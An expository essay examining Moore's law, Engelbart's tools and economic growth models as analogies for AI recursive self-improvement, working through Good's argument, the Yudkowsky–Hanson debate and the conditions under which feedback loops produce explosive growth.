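# Moore's law and other self-accelerating technologies as analogies for AI self-improvement

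## The claim, the analogies and the terms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, for a long time about two years. It has become a standard example in arguments about AI self-improvement, the prospect that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems. The example is appealing because engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips, so progress in chips has for decades helped produce more progress. Other technologies have a similar history. Machine tools cut the parts of better machine tools, and new technology in general makes an economy richer, which lets it pay for more research. How useful such cases are for predicting AI progress depends above all on how much of the growth the technology drove by itself and how much came from firms and governments adding ever more researchers and money.

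### Good's argument

The claim that people want to test is older than most of the evidence. The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument, which the research group Forethought takes as its starting point in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), has roughly this form:

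1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make. In the fuller passage, which the writer Vernor Vinge reproduced in *Technological Singularity*, Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, and predicted that such a machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. None did, which counts against his prediction but does not affect his argument.

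The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that the successor manages a further 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion needs a further premise about how large the improvements are and how soon they come. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed one, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) includes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the vocabulary. Even this premise may not be enough if better designs also become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive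 Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason, and add that the process may run into a bottleneck, an input that nothing else can easily replace.

So the missing premise concerns quantities, which cannot be derived from the meaning of "ultraintelligent". No one can yet observe an AI designing its successor without human help, either. Anthropic, an AI company whose own systems now write most of its code, says of this in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet". But there is a long record of technologies that contributed to their own improvement, so people turn to history.

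### Moore's law as Moore stated it

Gordon Moore was research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article behind Moore's law. Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each component cheaper, because they share the expense of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, however, a growing share of chips comes out faulty and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at about 50 components per chip. He judged that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten more years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He drew his trend line through only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

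Moore's law, then, describes a doubling in the number of components. Moore noted that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area, but he did not include speed in the trend he projected. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan points out in *Moore's Law proposed* that the familiar eighteen-month figure is not his either. It is usually attributed to David House, an executive at Intel, the company Moore later co-founded, and it referred to performance. The word "law" came from Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*.

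Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) showed that the smooth growth in complexity had several causes. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which multiply to 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100, the largest of the three, to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but the densest devices were already close to the maximum practical packing, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade. Semiconductor Engineering instead attributes the change to a shift of attention from dense memory chips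 to processors, but Moore's own paper argues from packing density.

### Two analogies

The simpler of the two main analogies is chips that help design chips. Moore raised this possibility in his 1965 article, writing that "newly devised design automation procedures" might take an engineer from a logic diagram to a finished circuit with no special engineering. Such software, now called electronic design automation, lays out, simulates and checks chip designs, and it runs on computers made from earlier chips. This directly parallels AI, where systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build the next systems.

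In the other analogy, new technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for research into newer technology. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can describe a country, where output means GDP, or a single AI firm, where it means revenue. A better model brings in more revenue, which the firm uses to buy more chips and data, and the next model is better again. They think this is already happening within firms.

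Design software does some of the research work, while revenue only pays for it, and someone must still find the researchers, equipment and ideas to spend the money on. A case that supports one of these mechanisms may therefore provide little evidence about the other.

### How a loop can slow down or speed up

Both analogies describe a feedback loop, in which a technology's output is an input to its own further improvement. Such a loop does not necessarily accelerate, as simple arithmetic shows.

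In this example, an imaginary technology's performance first doubles in 24 months, and its "pace" is the amount of performance that research adds per month. Each doubling adds twice as much performance as the one before (going from 1 to 2 adds one unit, and going from 2 to 4 adds two), so the pace must also double to keep the doubling time the same. The table shows the length, in months, of five successive doublings when nothing from outside the loop increases.

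| What each doubling of performance does to the pace | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no loop) | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 | 744 |
| Raises it 1.4 times | 24 | 34 | 48 | 68 | 96 | 270 |
| Doubles it | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 120 |
| Raises it 2.8 times | 24 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67 |

The technology that multiplies its own pace by 1.4 with every doubling has a feedback loop that cuts the time for five doublings from 744 months to 270, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. When the pace exactly doubles each time, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge, because any change in the strength of the loop makes growth slower or faster than exponential. When the pace more than doubles, growth is superexponential and each doubling takes less time than the one before. They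 call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that growth speeds up with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware.

If the rule in the bottom row held forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 82 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean this kind of growth to infinity in finite time, whereas Forethought uses the phrase for AI progress that a feedback loop makes very fast. No physical process could complete infinitely many doublings, and a feedback loop can weaken long before it reaches any ultimate limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at half its greatest possible efficiency, which can double in efficiency only once more. Progress would probably be rapid for a while and then slow down.

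The table leaves out hiring, which matters a great deal in real industries. If companies with the 1.4-fold loop add enough researchers during each doubling to raise the pace by another factor of 1.4, the doubling time stays at 24 months. It also stays at 24 months with no loop if the amount of research doubles each time. A constant doubling time in the historical record could therefore come from a self-sustaining loop, a weak loop supplemented by hiring, or no loop. Moore's law is the obvious case to check, since the amount of research behind it rose steeply.

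Checking this requires three more terms. Research effort is the amount of inputs (people, equipment, computing) used to improve a technology, adjusted for prices so that higher salaries alone don't count as more research. The return to research is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Diminishing returns describe how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology advances; the faster it gets harder, the lower the return to research.

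These terms help make sense of two findings that seem to conflict over whether progress in chips can accelerate itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the feedback from existing technology to new discoveries falls well below the threshold for acceleration when the number of researchers stays fixed. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs into computing hardware has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. That would comfortably meet its condition for a loop to accelerate, which is that a doubling of inputs more than doubles output.

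Forethought's rule applies to a closed loop, in which the technology itself supplies the research effort. Chips mostly did not do this. Putting twice as many components on a chip did not produce twice as many chip researchers. A high return to research is therefore compatible with a weak loop if most of the effort comes from outside. Forethought argues that AI systems might come to supply the effort themselves, but it expects a figure lower than five for that case, because AI at first replaces only the thinking part of research and because chips are getting closer to physical limits.

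### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems improving AI systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularised the term and may have coined it. Its meaning has since changed considerably. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, have sorted current definitions by how much they require. Some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, and METR's examples include Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, apply it only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

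LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* fits its place in this scheme a little awkwardly. It defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements, and contrasts this with ordinary self-improvement, which yields only a linear succession of gains. It then claims that once a system improves its ability to improve, each step yields exponentially more than the last. Like Good's "unquestionably", this is too strong, because the 1.4-fold technology in the table improves its ability to improve at every step and still slows down.

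Lambert's conditions, set out in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, are that the loop must be closed, that it must amplify itself so that the next models bring larger gains than the current ones, and that it must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. He doubts that AI development will meet them. He instead expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to the work but friction keeps the trend closer to linear than exponential.

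The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies even in discussions of a single company, Anthropic. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and told readers that this process is called recursive self-improvement. In an essay a month later, Anthropic used the term only for full autonomy and said that nobody had reached it. According to Cunningham's survey, Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding increase in AI laboratories' productivity.

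Which historical analogies apply depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. If any feedback counts, the chip industry has practised it for decades, and so, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, has almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. There are then many precedents, but they prove very little. If the term requires full autonomy, there are no precedents, since people directed the work in every past case. Full autonomy doesn't settle how fast progress will be either, because a fully automated loop can lose momentum if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. For reasons like these, METR's researchers stopped using the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is, which one can at least try to measure in both chips and AI.

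### Four questions for each case

Anyone who wants to use a past technology as evidence about AI research has to ask four things of it.

1. Is there a loop? One should be able to name the route by which the technology's output enters its own improvement. A steady doubling time is not enough, since outside effort can produce one.
2. How strong is the loop? With outside inputs fixed, doubling times would lengthen, stay the same or shrink, and the record may or may not allow us to tell which.
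3. How much of the growth came from growing outside inputs? If an industry hired ever more researchers to keep its trend going, the trend overstates what the loop could have done alone.
4. What limited it? In Moore's account of 1975 it was the packing of components, while chip size and line width still had room. For AI research Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, computing power and data among the candidates, and a past case is informative to the extent that its limits resemble these.

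## A thought experiment: chip engineers running on their own chips

A thought experiment can hold fixed the hiring and spending that make the historical record hard to interpret. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how much the pace of Moore's law would change if chip engineers used different computers, and how much if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they make. He expected almost no change in the first case and growth to infinity in the second. The essay was part of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

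### Weak and strong reinvestment

Yudkowsky begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and believes he is exploiting the power of recursion. But his cumulative earnings after t years have only gone from 100,000t to 100,500t, which is also a straight line. Buying another $100 bond every year hardly helps. To show why, Yudkowsky imagines the friend receiving an unexpected $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever happens, he will spend the windfall and his later income won't change, but if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, he will earn more from then on. Investing 0.1 percent of all earnings would also turn a windfall into higher later income, but the effect would be so weak that any stronger feedback loop would easily outgrow it.

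Finally the friend puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. His wealth y then grows in proportion to itself:

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y, so y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t)

It doubles about every 17 years. This growth is only exponential, but it meets Yudkowsky's standard for a strong loop, which is that adding to the stock reliably makes it grow faster.

### Older and newer computers for Intel

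Yudkowsky then applied the windfall test to an argument he attributed to a commenter, Tim Tyler, that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. (Tyler replied that he had not said quite this but would happily defend it.) Suppose that Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only 1998 computers. Or suppose that they received 2018 computers in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not copy the design. If computing power determined the speed of research, the old computers would cut progress to the number of transistors that engineers were adding each year in 1998, and the new ones might bring a doubling every 1.8 months. Yudkowsky thought both answers were far off and guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to 19 with the old computers or 17 with the new ones. He believed that computing was not the engineers' main constraint and that Intel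 spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers. He added that he did not work at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

His guess implies a very weak feedback loop. Ten years is between six and seven doublings of 18 months, so the machines in the sealed boxes are about a hundred times as powerful. If that shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, a hundredfold increase in computing power speeds up research by about 6 percent. This is an elasticity of about 0.012, meaning that research speeds up by about 0.012 percent when computing power rises by one percent and other inputs stay fixed.

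Several readers tried to correct him. One, called GenericThinker, objected that chips with hundreds of millions of transistors are too complex to design without simulation, and that 1998 hardware could not simulate them. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together and the cost would still be small compared with its income, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in process engineering, then reported that more computing power led to faster progress, that the relationship was probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small". He explained that engineers simulate a chip's physics to find its slowest signal paths, and that better simulation lets them work with tighter margins. Intel also could not easily replace fast processors with many slow ones, because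 software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had not known that the work relied so heavily on physical simulation.

Jed's testimony weakens the guess less than it first seems to. When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let engineers complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he also pointed out that manufacturing limits the number of transistors on a chip, and that improving manufacturing takes a lot of physical experiment, much of which would not go faster. He conservatively assumed that extra computing would not speed up manufacturing improvements at all. On that assumption, Intel would get more radical designs out of the sealed boxes but no more components per chip, which is the quantity Moore's law describes.

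The two halves of the test also measure different things. Taking computers away shows whether engineers can do without them, while adding better ones shows whether more computing brings more progress. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself wrote that designing a processor with two billion transistors requires computer assistance. But an input can be essential even if more of it would add little, as with electricity in an office. Only the sealed boxes from 2018 bear on whether the loop could accelerate, and Yudkowsky's guess is more plausible for that half of the test.

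Tyler had a different complaint, that the test leaves out most of the loop. Intel's chips help people all over the world write software, build monitors and share knowledge, and Intel's engineers then use the results. This is a fair criticism, because swapping the machines on the engineers' desks changes neither these outside contributions nor the income that better chips bring in. A low result would show that one route is weak, but the economy-wide loop could still be much stronger.

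### Putting the engineers on the chips

In Yudkowsky's second case, the researchers, customers, investors and everyone else are uploads, human minds copied into software, and they run on the chips that the industry produces. Robots with ever faster sensors and manipulators do the physical work, and chips have not yet reached physical limits. He used this scenario because it can be calculated, though he called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and did not think it was the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, since the minds in it get faster but not smarter.

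Let s be computer speed. Moore's law, loosely applied to speed, gives s = e^t, where one unit of t is the time in which speed grows by a factor of e. If speed doubles every 18 months, that unit is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Let y be the time that the engineers experience. Human engineers experience time at the ordinary rate, so y = t, and the historical record fits s = e^y as well as s = e^t. Yudkowsky preferred s = e^y because chips improve through thinking and experimenting, which take up the engineers' time, rather than through the passage of calendar time itself.

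For engineers who run on the chips the two formulas part ways, because their time passes at the speed of the chips:

dy/dt = s = e^y

Moving the y terms to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Speed is therefore s = 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity when t reaches C. If speed is 1 at the start, C is one unit of time, or 26 months.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 version, the engineers move to faster chips only after each full doubling. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months, and the following 18 take 4.5. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months. The equation gives a shorter time because the engineers speed up continuously during each doubling.

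| Doubling of speed | Human engineers | Uploads, moved after each doubling | Uploads, sped up continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 2nd | 18 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 4th | 18 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| All later doublings | no end | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Time to infinite speed | never | 36 | 26 |

This loop easily passes the windfall test. If the uploads were given chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge of how to make them, their research would go 64 times as fast. The elasticity is 1, compared with 0.012 under Yudkowsky's guess about the real Intel. AI resembles the uploads to the extent that AI systems do the research themselves, since they also run on chips. Where they only assist human researchers, the real Intel is the closer comparison.

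Yudkowsky accepted that physics would stop this growth short of infinity, and he also considered a temporary halt. Suppose chips designed by human engineers would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030. The uploads need the same ten years of work, but they do it at the speed of their own chips. If they started at human speed in 2008, they would reach the stall after eight doublings, running 256 times as fast as people, and get through it in two weeks. An earlier stall would last longer: five years if it came after the first doubling, and the full ten if it came at the very start. If research stops yielding improvements, speed stops rising, and Yudkowsky conceded that such a process could "bottleneck for a billion years".

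### The workforce behind the curve

The derivation assumes, based on history, that engineers working at a constant rate double computer speed every 18 months. But the industry kept hiring more engineers, so their combined rate of work grew. A commenter on the 2008 essay asked how much of Moore's law came from growth in the number of people working on it, and got no answer. If the steady doubling needed a growing workforce, then a fixed population of uploads would need more subjective time for each doubling than for the one before.

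If each doubling takes more work than the last, the explosion could slow down or never happen. With 20 percent more work each time, the first three doublings take 18, 10.8 and 6.5 calendar months, and the total for all doublings rises from 36 months to 45. If the work doubles each time, it cancels the engineers' gain in speed, and every doubling takes 18 months. This arithmetic treats one engineer at double speed as equal to two engineers. Yudkowsky would object that it undervalues speed, because he thinks ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred can do in a century.

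Earlier writers made the same simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a computer science community that machines gradually join. He wrote c for the size of the community, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers, with c and x both equal to 1 at the start:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

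Spending adds researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff put the time to infinity at 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the time to infinity less than five times as long.

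Solomonoff estimated that hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the whole field, would have cost $100 billion. If costs kept halving at the rate he assumed, the total would fall to $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which gives about 11 more years before the equations reach infinity. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but he thought a hundredfold growth of the community within those years very likely. He acknowledged that the continued fall in costs depended on technologies nobody had discovered yet, for which "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

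Under Solomonoff's second equation, progress is proportional to the size of the community, so doubling the number of human computer scientists should have halved the time it took for costs to halve. The number of researchers grew a great deal over the life of Moore's law, but the doubling time did not shrink in proportion. Either extra researchers contribute less than proportionally or the work became harder as they joined, and both possibilities weaken the forecast.

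The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the assumption openly in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He derived ordinary Moore's law from "an essentially constant number of humans" who add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, with each addition multiplying computer speed. When he let computers produce the knowledge instead, he got the same infinity that Yudkowsky found nine years later. He also got it in a mixed case he thought the most realistic, where people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Moravec admitted that the multiplying assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. When he assumed instead that speed grew only in proportion to knowledge, the infinity disappeared and growth was exponential.

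Yudkowsky (2013) presented the uploads more cautiously in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law kept the same slope even past the point where computers would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards and argued that the trend shows how fast human engineers have moved along some underlying curve of difficulty, so faster engineers should move along it faster. He thought it would be strange if minds that think a million times as fast as people, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, still needed 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

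He no longer argued for the 36 months, only that research would go substantially faster. But he also argued that under any steady curve of difficulty severe enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress, which they did. This argument holds only if human effort was constant. With effort growing exponentially, people could have sustained exponential progress despite difficulty too great for a fixed population of uploads.

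His own paper offers a partial answer. He wrote that Intel had invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in each generation of processors, but that computing power had grown faster than the investment. He repeated a remark by Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, that Intel does not employ 343 million people, which is presumably roughly how many it would have needed if hiring had kept pace with the chips. If he is right about the growth rates, each doubling took less than twice the work of the one before, and the uploads would still accelerate, though more slowly than the original derivation implies. He gave no detailed figures, and he noted that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law, in which case the smooth curve doesn't show how hard each step was.

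### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's argument relied too heavily on the word "recursive." If it means accelerating growth, someone has to show that sped-up researchers are recursive. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, someone has to show that the loop accelerates, since many do not. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither, and that recursion is the difference between a system that follows y = F(t) and a version of it that follows dy/dt = F(y). Hanson pointed out that no such equations appear in the discussion of Intel's computers, and that Yudkowsky had not said what separates a "tremendous" effect on research from a "fractional" one.

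Hanson was right that the definition was unclear. Yudkowsky claimed that when returns are less than proportional, the recursive version would grow more slowly than the original, and gave y = log t as an example. But the recursive version of that example, dy/dt = log y, soon far exceeds log t if y starts above 1.

Equations like Yudkowsky's have no dividing line between feedback strong enough to produce an infinity and feedback too weak to do so. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that if a quantity grows at a rate equal to itself raised to any power above 1, it reaches infinity in finite time, and that bringing the power closer to 1 only postpones the date. Even under Yudkowsky's guess about the real Intel, where other causes keep supplying an 18-month doubling and better computers add an elasticity of 0.012, speed becomes infinite after about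 180 years. An infinity in a model is therefore poor evidence of a strong feedback loop. The time until the acceleration becomes noticeable is much more informative, and the 180-year case looks exponential over the few decades of a normal forecast.

Hanson also said that the model left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. He had made this point at more length in a mailing-list exchange about Moravec's equations, *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999), where he recommended starting from equations that already explain past economic growth. These usually have several inputs, such as equipment, technology and population. Increasing any one of them alone brings diminishing returns, but increasing all of them together may still bring increasing returns. The question about a new technology is then whether the input it changes is important enough to tip the whole economy from diminishing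 to increasing returns.

Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that the entire economy runs on the chips and has fast robots, so that everything speeds up together. Suppose instead that half of the original 18 months is spent building factories and running physical experiments, and only the other half speeds up. Successive doublings then take 18, 13.5 and 11.3 months and never fall below 9, so the uploads at most double the pace of Moore's law rather than driving it to infinity. Yudkowsky recognised that sensors and manipulators might be the real constraint, and proposed using their rate of progress in the equation instead. That corrects the equation but leaves open how fast they would improve. Jed's remarks about physical experiments at Intel suggest that the constraint would be serious.

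### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had opened the debate with the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Engelbart's team went on to develop the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and demonstrated them publicly in 1968. Hanson considered this an almost ideal setting for a small group to get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

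Yudkowsky answered that the tools helped with too little of the work. Cutting and pasting text makes typing easier, but no word processor improves the mental processes that produce ideas, so an expected gain of 20 percent might be only 2 percent. Engelbart's team also produced only a small part of the technology it used. If a group makes 1 percent of the progress it relies on, a 50 percent gain in its productivity speeds up that progress by only half a percent. In later comments, Yudkowsky summarized the case by saying that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips".

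Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that the figure referred to gains people can reinvest in making better tools, to which ordinary office work contributes little. The distinction is reasonable, but neither man had measurements, and Engelbart's failure fits both explanations equally well. An AI system that does the inventive work itself would remove the obstacle Yudkowsky described, but if Hanson was right, it would still depend on improvements made by many other people and firms until it could produce most of those as well.

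## Growth models: when a feedback loop accelerates

Hanson's advice was to start from equations that already account for past growth, and economists have one for research. Its usual form descends from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors that a dollar buys, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year. L is research effort. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort produces only 1.4 times the progress, for instance because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. If β is 0, constant effort improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, so the percentage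 growth falls. If β is above 1, the amount added each year also falls.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = L^λ / A^β

When the technology doubles, g falls by a factor of 2^β unless effort rises enough to compensate. For g to hold steady, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, so each doubling of effort comes with λ/β doublings of technology. This ratio is the return to research, r = λ/β. (When effort grows exponentially, its cumulative total doubles as often as its yearly amount, so the earlier definition in terms of cumulative effort gives the same number.)

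### Where the effort comes from

How a technology grows depends heavily on who supplies L. The examples below set λ to 1 and start the technology growing at a continuous rate of 35 percent a year, which doubles it in about two years, as in Moore's law. They use economists' estimates of β, which are 0.2 for chips, based on the industry's record of research spending, and 3.1 for the whole economy.

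Suppose first that effort stays at its starting level. If A₀ and g₀ are the starting level and growth rate, the technology after t years is

A = A₀ × (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

Growth never stops, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. That is 15 percent longer for chips and more than eight times as long with the economy's β.

If outside effort grows exponentially, technology eventually grows exponentially too, at r times the rate of effort. For chips, effort must grow by 7 percent a year to sustain 35 percent annual growth. With a β of 3.1, the same growth would require effort to roughly triple every year. Jones's paper was about the case in which outside effort grows exponentially. Earlier models in effect set β to 0, so a larger research workforce meant permanently faster growth, and he argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts them. In his model, the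 long-run growth rate depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth.

Finally, the technology may supply the effort itself, so that L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then

g = g₀ × (A/A₀)^(λ−β)

This rises as the technology improves only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, solve an equation of this form and show that with a positive exponent, A passes every finite value before the date

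t* = 1 / ((λ − β) × g₀)

If chips did all the research on chips, λ − β would be 0.8, and t* would be 1/(0.8 × 0.35), or about 3.6 years. With the economy's β, λ − β is −2.1, and the growth rate drops from 35 percent to about 4 percent within ten years. The table gives the length of each doubling in years.

| Source of research effort | β | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
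| Outside effort growing 7% a year | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The technology itself | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fixed | 3.1 | 7.0 | 60 | 513 | 4,400 |
| The technology itself | 3.1 | 4.5 | 19 | 82 | 352 |

Yudkowsky's uploads are the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. With his 18-month starting doubling time, raising β to 0.2 only delays the point at which the model reaches infinity from 26 months to about 32. On these estimates, chip research did not get harder fast enough to prevent runaway growth, so the assumption that chips do all of the research is more open to doubt.

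The date of divergence is also less certain than the acceleration itself. A history in which effort grew by 7 percent and chips by 35 percent determines only the ratio λ/β. The same history would result if λ were 0.5 and β were 0.1, but the closed loop would then take 7.1 years to diverge, twice as long.

### Partial automation

Aghion and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This can happen if machines take over all production of goods while research continues at a steady pace. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which can happen if machines take over research. Their Type II example contains both loops that the two analogies describe, because machines do the research and part of the extra output pays for more machines.

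They also show that an explosion can happen even if machines don't do every task. In one example, machines perform half the tasks in producing goods and half the tasks in research, and β is 0.5. An explosion then follows if a one percent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a percent. Jones has since marked a mistake in the published proof and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct version.

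This result relies on a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which a one percent increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage, however plentiful that input already is. If machines do half of the research tasks, one percent more machines brings half a percent more research, even when there are already a million machines per researcher.

### The explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. The effective number of AI workers depends on the quality of the software, how much computation a dollar buys, and the money spent on chips, which grows with the economy's output. Growth is explosive if the extra work done by a one percent larger AI workforce eventually enlarges that workforce by more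 than another one percent.

Let f be the share of human tasks that AI has taken over in an activity, with subscripts S for software research, H for hardware research, T for research on all other technology and G for producing goods and services. In the simple Cobb-Douglas case the condition can be written as

r_S f_S + r_H f_H + f_G + r_T f_T / s > 1

where s is labour's share of national income. Each term is the percentage by which the AI workforce grows again through one route:

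- **Software research.** One percent more AI workers raise research effort by f_S percent, which eventually improves software by r_S times as much. The model puts r_S at about 1.
- **Hardware research.** The route is the same, but r_H is 1/0.2, or 5, so a given share of automation counts five times as much.
- **Goods and services.** AI workers directly raise output by s × f_G percent. Some of the extra output becomes buildings and equipment, which raise output further and multiply the effect by 1/s. The two factors cancel, leaving f_G.
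- **Other research.** Here r_T is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Accumulating equipment again multiplies the effect by 1/s. If labour receives 60 percent of income, the weight comes to about 0.54.

These weights add up to about 7.5. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, that share must exceed 1/7.5, or 13 percent. If AI automates tasks only in software and hardware research, the weights add up to 6 and the threshold is 17 percent. If it automates tasks only in hardware research, the weight is 5 and the threshold is 20 percent.

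Automating all of software research and nothing else gives a total of exactly 1, which is right at the threshold. Adding 5 percent automation in the other three activities raises the total to about 1.33. With that combination, the simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches infinity within six years, but it leaves out bottlenecks.

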